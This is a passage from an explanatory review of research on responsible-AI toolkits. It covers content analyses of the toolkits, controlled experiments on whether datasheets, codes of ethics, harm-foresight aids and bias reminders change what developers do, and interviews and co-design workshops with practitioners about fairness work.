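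Specific promises are easier to judge than general ones. Facebook hoped to require fairness assessments eventually, which is consistent with almost anything it did afterwards. Its plan for Instagram's model cards had a deadline, so anyone with access to the company's records could check whether the company met it.

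## What researchers found when they read the toolkits

From 2019 onwards, several teams reviewed the toolkits one by one, which most critics of ethics washing had not done. Their reviews ranged from 17 toolkits to more than 200. The teams agree that most toolkits serve the people who build AI and offer little to the people it affects. They disagree about whether toolkits neglect the early stages of a project, largely because they read different toolkits and counted different things.

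### How content analysis works

Content analysis is a repeatable procedure for drawing conclusions from documents. Researchers choose the documents, write a codebook (a list of questions with the permitted answers), and apply it to each document. One question might be who should use the toolkit, with answers such as developers, managers and members of the public. The researchers then count the answers, or compare the passages that got the same answer.

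Some teams write the codebook before they start reading, which makes counting easy. Others develop the categories as they read, which makes them more likely to notice something unexpected but makes their work harder to repeat.

Two people can read the same toolkit differently. In *Building Trustworthy AI Solutions* (2021), Crockett, Colyer and colleagues had two experts score each toolkit, and the scores matched 72% of the time. A third expert then scored the toolkits on which the first two had seriously disagreed.

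Raw agreement can mislead because readers sometimes agree by chance. If two people each labelled 90% of toolkits "for developers" at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected from chance, then subtracting the result from 1. If the same two people agreed 90% of the time, alpha would be 1 − 0.10/0.18, or only about 0.44. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reached 0.88 when labelling the project stages a tool addresses and 0.82 when labelling the people it addresses. They measured agreement on a small subset and labelled the rest separately. High scores like these show that the readers understood the codebook in the same way, but not that its questions were the right ones.

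### A close reading of 27 toolkits

Wong and colleagues searched for toolkits using phrases that a practitioner might type into Google, such as "AI ethics toolkit", and dropped 30 of their 57 candidates. Of those 30, seven seemed to have few users, ten covered other kinds of technology or mainly offered information, and the other 13 included classroom materials and services behind a paywall. They chose the remaining 27 for variety, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of all toolkits has a given fault. Technology companies helped produce 16 of them, universities six and non-profits six. Eleven included open-source code.

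The researchers asked what ethical language the makers used to justify a toolkit, who they expected to do the work of ethics, and what they thought that work involved. They first recorded each toolkit's maker, audience, goals and references to the stages of building a model. Each of the three researchers then read a third of the toolkits closely and copied relevant passages onto sticky notes on a shared online whiteboard, and the group sorted the notes into themes.

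Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew of gaps between what companies say about ethics and what they do, and that they framed their questions to bring out such gaps. A team with other interests might have picked more flattering passages. But they quote their evidence at length, so a sceptical reader can check it against the toolkits.

The makers gave different reasons for using their toolkits. Fairlearn's documentation defines unfairness by the harm it does to people. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit is pitched to governments as a way to manage risk, and integrate.ai promises "quick business wins" in its guide. Almost none of the toolkits discuss moral philosophy. A business argument may persuade a manager who would ignore any other, but it gives that manager no reason to keep using the toolkit when fairness costs money.

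Most toolkits treat ethics as technical work for individuals. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, for instance, requires someone who can run the software and understand the result. Deon's makers want to remind "developers that have influence over how data science gets done", but Wong and colleagues doubt that developers usually have that much influence. Fairlearn's documentation described fairness as both a social and a technical problem, but the toolkit mostly supported technical work. After the researchers read it, Fairlearn's contributors added explanations of social-science concepts and of the abstraction traps.

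Many toolkit makers also advise teams to involve the people an AI system might affect, without explaining how. In its Harms Modeling exercise, Microsoft tells teams to seek information from people who might be harmed, but lists only the professions that build the product as participants. A bank's team could learn from the exercise that it should talk to applicants the loan model refused, but not how to find them or what to do if they objected to the loan itself.

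The toolkits offer even less help with power at work. IDEO's AI Ethics Cards say that every team member should feel able to raise a "Pause flag" if a feature doesn't seem human-centred, but they don't cover what happens if the manager wants to carry on. That is a serious omission if, as practitioners report in interviews, deadlines discourage people from raising concerns at all. Only the Design Ethically Toolkit, written by an individual technology worker, gave users resources for organising at work. A company's legal department seems unlikely to approve such material.

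Wong and colleagues would keep toolkits but recommend adding methods from social research, help with communicating across professions, and exercises for mapping who holds power in an organisation. They also want toolkits to treat ethics as something workers pursue together, through unions if necessary.

### Who the tools are for

An earlier review had a more practical aim. In *A Typology of AI Ethics Tools, Methods and Research* (2019), Morley and colleagues reviewed 425 sources on how to develop an ethical algorithm. They translated five principles (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability) into concrete system requirements and sorted the sources accordingly, so a developer could look up tools for a particular principle. But the review focused on help for developers, so it couldn't show whether anyone else lacked tools.

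Ayling and Chapman (2021), in *Putting AI ethics to work*, compared AI ethics tools with older ways of checking technology. Someone planning a dam, for example, may have to study the river and consult the public first. The researchers collected 169 documents from 2016 to 2020 and kept the 39 that contained a practical tool. Sixteen were impact assessments, all of which used a checklist or questionnaire. Five of these included a process for public participation, one included a study of conditions beforehand, and none included a way to measure change afterwards. Only five of the 39 tools had any external element, such as certification or a public register.

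The missing baseline matters because a bank that completed one of these assessments would have no record of how its loan officers had treated applicants before it adopted the model, so it couldn't tell later whether the model was an improvement.

With small firms in mind, Crockett and colleagues scored 77 toolkits, published between 2017 and July 2021, on 33 criteria, giving 0 for weak support, 1 for moderate and 2 for strong. Fairness received at least moderate attention in 95% of the toolkits. But 83% had no training material, 69% had no worked examples or case studies, and 90% showed little or no sign that a small firm had ever adopted them.

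The team also held discussions and workshops with small businesses, mostly around Manchester. One data scientist "did not know some of this existed". Participants found guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator long and complicated. They weren't sure how to involve the public or what they would gain from it, and they worried about giving away trade secrets. Many of the few dozen participants were already in a publicly funded AI programme, so other firms may know even less. Their comments suggest that the lack of guidance Wong and colleagues identified is a real obstacle, at least for companies without a research department.

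Kuehnert and colleagues compiled 226 tools, mostly from academic papers, and labelled each by the people and project stages it addressed. Only 82 (36%) came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective, and even a hypothetical case study or a test of the code counted. RAND's *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI* identified over 230 tools in Britain and the United States and also found limited evidence of formal assessment.

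Of the 82 tools, 78% were meant for developers and 54% for designers. Far fewer were meant for an organisation's leaders (18%), end-users (11%) or affected communities (10%). Tools for communities mostly help after a system is in use. For example, one browser extension tells people about organisations that might be targeting them with political adverts, but the adverts may already have appeared by then.

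### Why the counts differ

| Review | Sample | Finding about people outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 27 toolkits, found in 2021 | Many makers advise involving them, but few explain how |
| Ayling and Chapman | 39 tools, from 2016 to 2020 | 5 of 16 impact assessments include public participation |
| Crockett and colleagues | 77 toolkits, from 2017 to 2021 | 53% leave out the public, and 8% strongly encourage its participation |
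| Kuehnert and colleagues | 82 tools with some validation, out of 226 | 10% address affected communities |

All four reviews found that the toolkits give outsiders a small part, but how small depends on how a review defines taking part. Crockett and colleagues gave some credit to toolkits that moderately encouraged teams to seek the public's opinion, and nearly half did. Kuehnert and colleagues asked whether a tool addressed affected communities as people with a role of their own, and far fewer did.

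The reviews conflict more directly over the early stages of a project. Crockett and colleagues judged that 80% of the toolkits they reviewed emphasised getting the conception stage right, and Ayling and Chapman also found many tools for this stage. But in the 2025 review, only 17% of the validated tools addressed whether a system was worth building, while 60% addressed statistical modelling.

Different samples probably explain most of this. The two 2021 reviews included many questionnaires, government guides and manuals for buying AI, which people use before a project starts. Kuehnert and colleagues searched academic databases, where technical methods are common, and calculated their percentages only for validated tools. Code is easier to validate than a discussion exercise. They also classified each tool by the stage it is about, not the stage at which people use it, so they counted a model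 card under modelling even if its readers open it after launch. The criticism that toolkits come too late therefore applies more to research tools than to guidebooks, though even a guidebook for the first week of a project may assume that the project will go ahead.

The agreement between the reviews is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their samples overlap. At least six toolkits, including AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, appear in both Wong and colleagues' sample and Ayling and Chapman's. Kuehnert and colleagues added tools from five earlier reviews, including Ayling and Chapman's. Three of the four samples in the table end in 2021 or earlier, before companies released guardrail models such as Llama Guard, so those reviews mainly describe earlier fairness libraries, checklists and guidebooks.

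### Access or power

In *Playing with Power Tools*, Petterson, Cheng and Chandra (2023) read 17 toolkits that promise to make design in general, not just AI design, more equitable. They judged the toolkits partly by the philosopher Nancy Fraser's account of justice, which requires respect for people outside the dominant culture, a fairer distribution of resources, and a voice in decisions for everyone affected.

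Researchers found two ideas of equity in the toolkits. One is giving more people access to technology; for example, a bank might make its loan app work for blind applicants. The other is giving more people the power to decide what technology does; for example, the bank might let borrowers help decide what kinds of loan to offer. Most of the toolkits focused on access and left the decisions with professional designers.

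Many toolkits also relied on design thinking, a method popularised by IDEO that starts with empathising with users. Critics object that designers who have imagined how a poor borrower feels may think they don't need to talk to poor borrowers.

Petterson and colleagues define equity as including a transfer of power to marginalised groups, which is a demanding standard. A toolkit that aimed only to make products accessible would fail it even if the toolkit did what it promised. Their criticism is fairer when a toolkit's makers claim to tackle oppression but offer only accessibility advice.

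Hollanek (2024), in *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, reviewed earlier reviews of toolkits and concluded that most toolkits rest on a reductionist idea of ethics, which limits how much they can change. Toolkits often left out values such as solidarity and environmental sustainability, and their makers used terms like "participatory design" in ways that made real participation harder. The paper mostly synthesizes other people's readings, so it contributes more argument than evidence. Hollanek still thinks toolkits are worth using, as long as nobody oversells them, and points to alternatives that draw on feminist theory and critical design.

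### One toolkit, two verdicts

Crockett and colleagues ranked Microsoft's Responsible Innovation toolkit first among the 77 toolkits they reviewed. It includes three exercises. In Judgment Call, a team writes imaginary product reviews from the viewpoints of different people. In Harms Modeling, the team considers possible injuries, denied services and threats to rights. In a Community Jury, the team spends two or three hours discussing a product with people the product affects. The reviewers praised the toolkit's ability to engage the public but noted that it had no worked examples or training guides.

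Wong and colleagues read the same three exercises and cited two of them, Harms Modeling and Community Jury, as examples of how little guidance teams get. Both verdicts are reasonable. The first is relative to other toolkits, most of which barely mention the public, and the second is relative to what a team would need to involve people well.

Neither team watched a jury take place, and reading the instructions can't show how one would go. A company with experienced user researchers might run a good jury from a page of instructions, while another might follow the same page, invite its most loyal customers and learn nothing. Makers' intentions are also an unreliable guide to whom a tool reaches. Kuehnert and colleagues count model cards among the few validated tools that address leaders, end-users and affected communities, but a borrower whom a bank turns down may never hear that a card exists.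 In August 2025, RAi UK still reported a lack of evidence on how people use toolkits and which ones work.

### Toolkits built on different assumptions

Some toolkits avoid the faults that the reviewers describe. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which gives the public questions to ask about government technology, predates most of the criticism and is one of the 27 toolkits that Wong and colleagues reviewed. It is meant to work through outside pressure, so it doesn't depend on a sympathetic developer. Crockett and colleagues named it as one of only six toolkits that strongly included the public.

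These reviews provide little information about its use. Wong and colleagues included only toolkits with some indication of use, but they relied on signs such as search rankings and practitioners' reading lists. A fair test would be to check, in campaigns where residents asked the questions, whether officials answered them and whether any agency changed or dropped a system as a result.

There is slightly more evidence about Consequence Scanning, an exercise from the British non-profit Doteveryone. A team spends as little as 90 minutes discussing how a product might affect people and the environment, and how to prevent the harms. Small firms that tried it in the Manchester workshops found it useful, but said they would need the staff and time to use it at work. Crockett and colleagues add that a design group at the software company Salesforce had reportedly adopted it, which is evidence that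 the exercise was used but not that it changed a product.

Researchers have also tried to improve how people make toolkits. Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues held four workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers to connect responsible AI with value sensitive design, an established method for considering human values throughout the design process (*Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, 2024).

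*A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) describes the most deliberate response to the criticism, a toolkit for complying with the EU's AI Act. An Italian AI company proposed a compliance tool to a British academic centre in late 2022. The academics wanted one that also drew on feminist, anti-racist and disability-rights thinking, and the company agreed. The two teams met online every week for about a year and a half, held two workshops in person, and took advice from a board that included people from large and small AI companies. A global consulting firm bought the Italian company during the project, but the work continued.

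The teams chose a web application, mainly for product managers, who can assign tasks to colleagues and download a record of the answers. It is intended especially for small and medium-sized organisations that build high-risk systems, such as a bank's loan model. The academics proposed going further than the Act by guiding teams through discussions with affected people and helping them set up ways for those people to complain. They wanted to simplify compliance without oversimplifying the ethical questions.

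These aims may conflict. A product manager who uses the application to meet a legal deadline has a reason to finish the compulsory tasks and skip the rest, including the additions on justice, which would then be as optional as any earlier toolkit. Many companies have yet to face that choice because the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

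## Controlled experiments on developers

Researchers who test responsible-AI tools usually study whether developers can use them, and seldom whether using them changes anything. Berman and colleagues read 37 publications about evaluations of 27 tools and found only four that directly discussed effectiveness. Two described early trials of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. A third asserted that a guide's effect on society came from its effectiveness, and the fourth only remarked that usability measures capture part of what makes a project succeed.

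Controlled experiments can provide better evidence, but Deng and colleagues found only two among 161 studies of industry practice. Dissertations, workshop papers, and studies of students or general software developers add a few more. Together, they have tested a code of ethics, reminders about bias, documentation, and aids for foreseeing harm.

### Noticing a problem

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. Boyd gave a datasheet to 11 of 23 machine-learning engineers, chosen at random. All 23 spent about 25 minutes planning a system for a jewellery chain that wanted to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour on its security cameras. Boyd gave them 171 photographs of faces, about 89% of which looked white and 71% male, and asked them to think aloud as they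 worked.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet mentioned an ethical problem before Boyd began asking questions, compared with four of the 12 without one. Boyd concludes that the datasheet group noticed problems earlier as well as more often, but "earlier" only means before the interview. Boyd didn't trust the exact times because some engineers seemed to realise gradually that something was wrong. All 12 engineers without a datasheet eventually mentioned a problem, five of them only when Boyd asked directly about ethics. One engineer who had a datasheet never opened it and didn't mention a problem even when asked.

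With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. An experiment would need about 40 engineers in each group to have a good chance of confirming the difference.

The datasheet was also unusually frank. Boyd wrote it for the experiment and stated in it that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them might not have agreed to their use. The experiment therefore partly tested whether engineers pay attention to a written warning. A bank's datasheet that didn't mention the applicants the bank never lent to wouldn't help in the same way. But on three of the six occasions when Boyd's datasheet prompted someone to notice a problem, the engineer was reading a technical passage, such as one on how the makers had selected the images. Plain description may therefore help even when nobody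 labels it as an ethical concern.

Datasheets and model cards can help only if someone fills them in properly. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) introduced DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It prompts them to write a model card while they are building the model, and particularly to complete the sections on ethics. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, data scientists who had DocML documented their models in ways that made quality easier to manage, and thought more deliberately about ethical concerns. Neither this experiment, which studied writers, nor Boyd's, which studied readers, shows that cards written with such a tool would lead the next team to choose a more suitable model.

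Other tools try to help developers foresee harms that no document mentions. *Farsight* (2024) describes one for people who write prompts for language models. The tool shows them reports of past AI incidents and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms. The researchers recruited 42 people at Google, half of them software engineers. Each listed the possible harms of an email summariser unaided, then used a tool to do the same for a program that detects toxic text, and then worked unaided again on an article summariser. Comparing the first and last lists tests whether people learned something they could still use without the tool.

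The study also had a demanding comparison. Participants used the full tool, a reduced version, or a guide that combined Microsoft's Harm Modeling exercise with an academic list of types of harm. A new tool should be better than the free advice developers can already find, and comparing it with nothing can't show whether it is.

The answers were difficult to score. Seven people with experience of responsible AI, four of whom also wrote the paper, rated 989 harms for likelihood and severity. Three of them rated each harm, without knowing which tool had produced it. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Average ratings are therefore weak evidence for any of the tools. Counting harms is more reliable, but a participant can get a high count by listing trivial ones.

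### Developers who think it doesn't apply to them

People who volunteer for a study of responsible AI probably care about it already. To reach people who don't, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, advertised a study about evaluating machine-learning models in general and turned away applicants who reported a strong interest in responsible AI. They recruited 29 practitioners, but after talking to them still classed five as committed advocates.

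Each participant completed two parts of Microsoft's impact assessment form for a project of their own. They did one part without help. For the other, they read two stories, written by a language model, about harm their project might cause. Some received ordinary stories, and others received what the researchers call sticky stories, designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one example, a maintenance system keeps delaying repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until a disabled employee gets trapped inside.

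| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the part without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the part with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed without stories | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed with stories | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm added with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Everyone did the part without stories first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change between the two parts. Any such effect applied equally to both groups, so the comparison between the two kinds of story is more reliable. The stories were about the same length, so reading time for two of them can't account for the extra eight minutes. But participants could ask for more stories, and one participant spent 31 minutes working through five.

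The five committed advocates listed about as many harms with either kind of story, as Nahar and colleagues expected. This suggests that experiments on enthusiasts could miss the benefits of a tool meant for everyone else, but five people is a small sample.

A surprising story may also describe something that will never happen. One participant, who worked on code generation, called a sticky story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", though he then accepted that his system could favour English. The researchers counted categories of harm without rating how likely each harm was, so a bank's team could score well by imagining a bizarre failure of its loan model while overlooking an ordinary one, such as refusing too many creditworthy applicants.

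### Deciding what to do

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether written principles affect developers' choices. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them the code. Everyone then considered 11 scenarios about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers, and for each chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

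The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any scenario, among either students or professionals. Excluding two students who had barely looked at the code didn't change this result. The researchers didn't track whether the professionals read the full version.

The experiment is good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a small one. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would usually have missed an effect of one changed answer in ten. In a scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the actions, compared with 50% of those who didn't, and even this gap wasn't significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Both groups had been told that the company was ethical, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general statement of values. That is probably the right question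 for a company that already has such a statement.

The result suggests that reminding developers to be ethical may achieve little if they already mean to be. Of the 168 participants, 159 thought that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. The result doesn't show that checklists fail, because a toolkit usually gives more specific instructions than a code of ethics.

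One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write software to evade a test, but 12 of the other 44 said they would. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned anyone to know about Volkswagen, so students who follow the news may differ in other ways from those who don't. Still, this result and the memorable stories are reasons to test whether vivid cases work better than general rules.

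The engineers in Boyd's study came closer to making an ordinary technical decision. Once they noticed that the photographs were mostly of white men, most wanted to change the mix, and eight suggested collecting more data. But they disagreed about the right mix. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers or the US population, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and two wanted whatever mix would make the system about equally accurate for everyone. Two considered artificially darkening the photographs of white people, though one of them soon decided this was probably a bad idea because facial features differ too.

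Four engineers, all with a datasheet, considered replacing the photographs altogether, and one without a datasheet considered stopping the project. Several worried about privacy, but only two suggested doing anything about it. Many of these ideas came up only after Boyd asked for them, so they are better evidence of what engineers can think of than of what they would do at work. A datasheet may also alert a team to a problem without helping it agree on a solution.

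Two months after the sticky-stories experiment, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting more varied people when collecting data, or checking labels more strictly. The three who had read ordinary stories mostly reported vague intentions or no change. The researchers rightly draw no statistical conclusion, since people who had done something had more reason to reply and nobody checked their accounts.

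### Changing the model

The largest experiment, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), also measured finished models most directly. About 400 engineers each built a working algorithm to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of personal details found on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people. Most of the engineers were taking a university machine-learning bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. The researchers already knew the 20,000 people's scores, so they could measure every error, which a bank can't do for the applicants it refuses.

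The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups.

| Training data | Advice |
|---|---|
| Some kinds of people under-represented, as often happens in practice | None |
| No such gaps | None |
| Same gaps as the first group | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Same gaps as the first group | The reminder, plus a plain-language paper on correcting for such gaps |

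Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of the benefit came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with better data worked longer on their algorithms and responded more strongly to financial or other incentives. The researchers think extra work is more worthwhile when the data are good because each hour achieves more.

The reminder also made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance and not bias. In this context, bias means that predictions are wrong in the same direction on average, and variance means that they are scattered around their average. For a group of predictions of the same score:

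average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a woman would score 270, and three engineers' algorithms predict 230, 250 and 270. The average prediction is 250, which is 20 too low. The average squared error is 667, of which 400 comes from bias and 267 from variance. If a reminder leads the engineers to work more carefully, their algorithms might predict 245, 250 and 255. The average squared error falls to 417, but the average prediction is still 20 too low.

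A plausible explanation is that engineers who have just read a warning check their work again and avoid erratic models. But extra care can't supply information about people who are missing from the data, and engineers who don't know how to correct for the gap will probably reproduce it. A bank that judged such a reminder by overall accuracy would consider it a success, even though applicants from a neighbourhood missing from the data might be no better off.

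The technical paper was meant to provide the missing knowledge by explaining methods such as giving more weight to groups underrepresented in the data. Engineers who understood the paper reduced bias, but most didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. They may have spent time on the paper instead of the model, or applied its methods badly.

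The experiment randomised who received the paper but not who understood it. Participants who understood it may already have been better engineers, so training everyone to understand it might help less than their results suggest.

This is relevant to fairness libraries, which also assume their users know some statistics. But a library carries out the correction itself, so it might avoid the step where most of these engineers failed. A useful follow-up experiment would give some engineers the paper and others the same method as a few lines of ready-made code.

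Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that engineers who were women, belonged to minorities or scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased algorithms. But algorithms written by men tended to make the same errors as each other, so averaging the predictions of a man's algorithm and a woman's gave better results than averaging those of two men's.

### How far the effects reached

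| Experiment | Participants | What they received | Outcome measured | Level of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | 23 | A datasheet or none | Problems mentioned | Between use and decision |
| Bhat and colleagues | 16 | DocML | Documentation, and attention to ethics | Between use and decision |
| *Farsight* | 42 | One of two versions of the tool, or a guide | Harms listed | Between use and decision |
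| Nahar and colleagues | 29 | Sticky or ordinary stories | Time spent and harms listed | Between use and decision |
| McNamara and colleagues | 168 | A code of ethics or a general statement | Choices in scenarios | Decision, but imaginary |
| Cowgill and colleagues | About 400 | Better data, a reminder, a reminder with guidance, or none of these | Errors of working algorithms | Product, but never used on anyone |

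Most of the outcomes fall between the second and third of the five levels of effect. A developer who uses a tool may notice something without changing any decision. The experiments that measured noticing had encouraging results, but they were the smallest. Of the two largest, one found no detectable effect from a code of ethics, and the other found a disappointing effect from technical guidance.

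This might mean that tools help people see problems more than they help them act. It might also reflect who ran the studies and which ones were published. The people who tested DocML, Farsight and sticky stories had built them, and small studies are easier to publish when they find an effect. McNamara and colleagues, who found no effect, tested a code of ethics they hadn't written. The experiments also tested different kinds of help, so comparing them can't show whether the results differed because of the type of tool or the type of outcome measured.

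None of the six experiments measured what happened to people outside the study, and none gave a fairness library to some developers but not others, so they provide only indirect evidence about the best-known toolkits of 2018.

### What the experiments leave out

Researchers often recruit students because they are easier to reach than staff. In McNamara and colleagues' experiment, 40% of the professionals said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 19% of the students. A study of students alone would therefore have underestimated professionals' willingness to write it. Experience may not be the whole reason for the difference, because the professionals were also older and came through a survey company. The code of ethics had no detectable effect on either group, so students were a reasonable guide to its effect on professionals.

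The distinction between students and staff isn't always clear. Over half the participants in Cowgill and colleagues' bootcamps had already graduated, and 31% had worked for a well-known company. The bootcamp participants averaged about a year of work experience, compared with almost four years for the freelancers.

The setting probably matters more than who takes part. Boyd's engineers each received a $40 gift card for an hour-long session with a researcher listening, and they risked nothing by criticising the jewellery chain. The experiment also took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about race and policing. This may have made engineers in both groups quicker to notice the problem, and so reduced the datasheet's effect.

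Berman and colleagues point out that a practitioner who finds it easy to document a dataset in a test may still fail to get a manager's support for spending time on it. Before designing the sticky stories, Nahar and colleagues saw a similar problem while observing about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. A governance team there offered templates, training and personal coaching, but the data scientists mostly ignored the assessment templates. One developer said she would use them only if she had to, and one team filled them in afterwards to satisfy clients. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the immediate reply was "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project."

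Managers can strengthen a tool's effect as well as weaken it. A manager who refuses to release a model without a fairness report could make a mediocre library more effective at work than in any laboratory. The experiments can't show which happens more often, because none of them gave a manager authority over how other people used the tool. Two of Boyd's participants were managers and nine of Farsight's were product managers, but they had no such authority in the experiments.

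### A trial inside a firm

A better experiment would take place in a company, or a group of companies, with several hundred teams that regularly release models affecting people. Researchers would randomly assign whole teams, since colleagues share code and advice. Half the teams would get a fairness library this year and the other half next year, which might make managers more willing to take part than if some teams never got it.

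The researchers could test the effect of assigning responsibility at the same time. In half the teams with the library and half of those without it, the company would name one person who has to approve the model's error rates before release. Comparing the four groups would show whether the library works by itself or only when someone has the authority to act on its results. All the teams should get the same short reminder about bias, because Cowgill and colleagues found that a reminder alone can improve accuracy.

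Berman and colleagues recommend testing each step by which a tool is supposed to achieve its goal. Here, logs would record which teams ran the library. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had the library would read the records of each release and judge whether concern about fairness had changed anything. Independent analysts would then use the same method to calculate error rates for the live models in all four groups. For a lender, they would also track who received loans and who repaid them. People affected by the models should have a say in choosing these measures, since a bank and its borrowers may disagree about what counts as an improvement.

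The trial would have to be large. If teams without the library change one release in ten because of a fairness problem, and the library would double that rate, researchers would need about 200 releases with it and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if releases by the same team resemble each other. Few companies could manage this alone. Pooling releases from several companies would also show whether the result depends on one company's culture, which Berman and colleagues consider a serious risk. They suggest that researchers record things like pressure from management and staff enthusiasm, so that others can judge whether the result would hold in their own workplace.

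The experiment also poses an ethical problem, because the analysts might discover that a team without the library is about to release a seriously discriminatory model. They would have to intervene even if that compromised the comparison, so they would need to agree beforehand on how bad a result must be before they do, much as doctors do in medical trials. Intervening would make the library look less effective than it is, because the worst models in the comparison group would also improve.

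The company should also publish its plan in advance and commit to releasing the results. Berman and colleagues could study only public evaluations, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company has run a trial like this and withheld a bad result.

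## Interviews and workshops with practitioners

Researchers have mostly relied on asking practitioners to learn what happens when a developer takes a bad result to a manager, since an experiment on developers working alone can't show this. In a semi-structured interview, researchers start from a list of questions and follow up on whatever seems important. In a think-aloud session, a participant describes her thinking while using a tool. In a co-design workshop, a tool's potential users help design it. These methods can uncover reasons that logs of software use would not contain, but people forget things, and some want to protect themselves or their employers.

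### What product teams needed

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. They found some interviewees by searching the news for products accused of bias and writing to the teams responsible. Many people refused to take part because they feared bad publicity or giving away trade secrets. Those who agreed may have cared unusually strongly about fairness, so the obstacles they described probably affect less motivated teams at least as much.

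To learn what people needed, not just what they thought of existing tools, the researchers asked them to recall a fairness problem and imagine an oracle that could answer any question about it. An engineer working on automated essay marking wanted to ask which schools to collect essays from. The model needed high-scoring essays by African American students, but these were rare in the data, and marking every essay to find more would have cost too much.

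Most methods in fairness libraries take the dataset as given, but practitioners usually changed it. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% said they had collected more training data, the most common response. A later experiment by Cowgill and colleagues gave this approach some support, since better data reduced bias more than any advice did.

But more data isn't always easy to get. One image-captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but kept misidentifying major ones from others. A developer said that adding photographs sounded simple, but that nobody on the team knew what all these people looked like.

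Fairness libraries also require data on which group each person belongs to, and many teams had this information only for whole schools or regions, if at all. Figures for a whole school can mislead, for example if only its gifted pupils use the product. A team working on automated hiring wrote a program to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. A data scientist called it "buggy", and the team decided not to use it.

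Without good tests, teams often learned about problems from customers or the press. One software engineer said that you release a model and find out it is unfair "if someone raises hell online". But the captioning developer said a carefully designed test set had revealed that the system often labelled female doctors as nurses, a mistake the team traced to imbalances in its training data.

In the survey, 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none. Interviewees often worked on fairness in their own time. Some wanted measurements mainly to persuade colleagues that a problem existed. A manager of a translation system said it would be much easier to get a problem fixed with a hundred examples of it than with a single complaint.

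### A checklist designed with its users

When Microsoft's researchers began work on their fairness checklist, they had a warning from aviation about how checklists can fail. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the pre-flight checklists that airlines used, and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant and sometimes missed critical actions. Misuse of checklists contributed to several crashes in the 1980s.

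To avoid a similar mismatch, Madaio, Stark and colleagues held 14 interviews and 27 workshops with 48 practitioners for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). Participants used sticky notes to suggest changes to a draft checklist and coloured dots to mark the items their teams would find easy or hard. In later workshops they also discussed storyboards of teams using the checklist well or badly, and drew their own. They expected two tasks to be especially hard to fit into their work: getting the views of people the system might affect, and monitoring fairness after launch.

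Madaio, Stark and colleagues drew on interviews and workshops with practitioners to write the *AI Fairness Checklist*, which Microsoft publishes on its website. The checklist covers six stages, from imagining a system to maintaining it after launch, and includes a warning that looking at race, gender and age separately can hide harms to people who belong to several groups at once. It has no pass marks, partly because participants feared that teams would game them. One participant expected that "highly procedural processes" would lead to "really procedural understandings of fairness".

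Other participants wanted numbers because numbers get attention. One suggested that a vice-president should see a quarterly list rating each product manager green, yellow or red for fairness. That might make managers care about the checklist, but it would also give them a reason to get a green mark in the easiest way. The workshops couldn't show which effect would be larger because most participants had never used the checklist at work.

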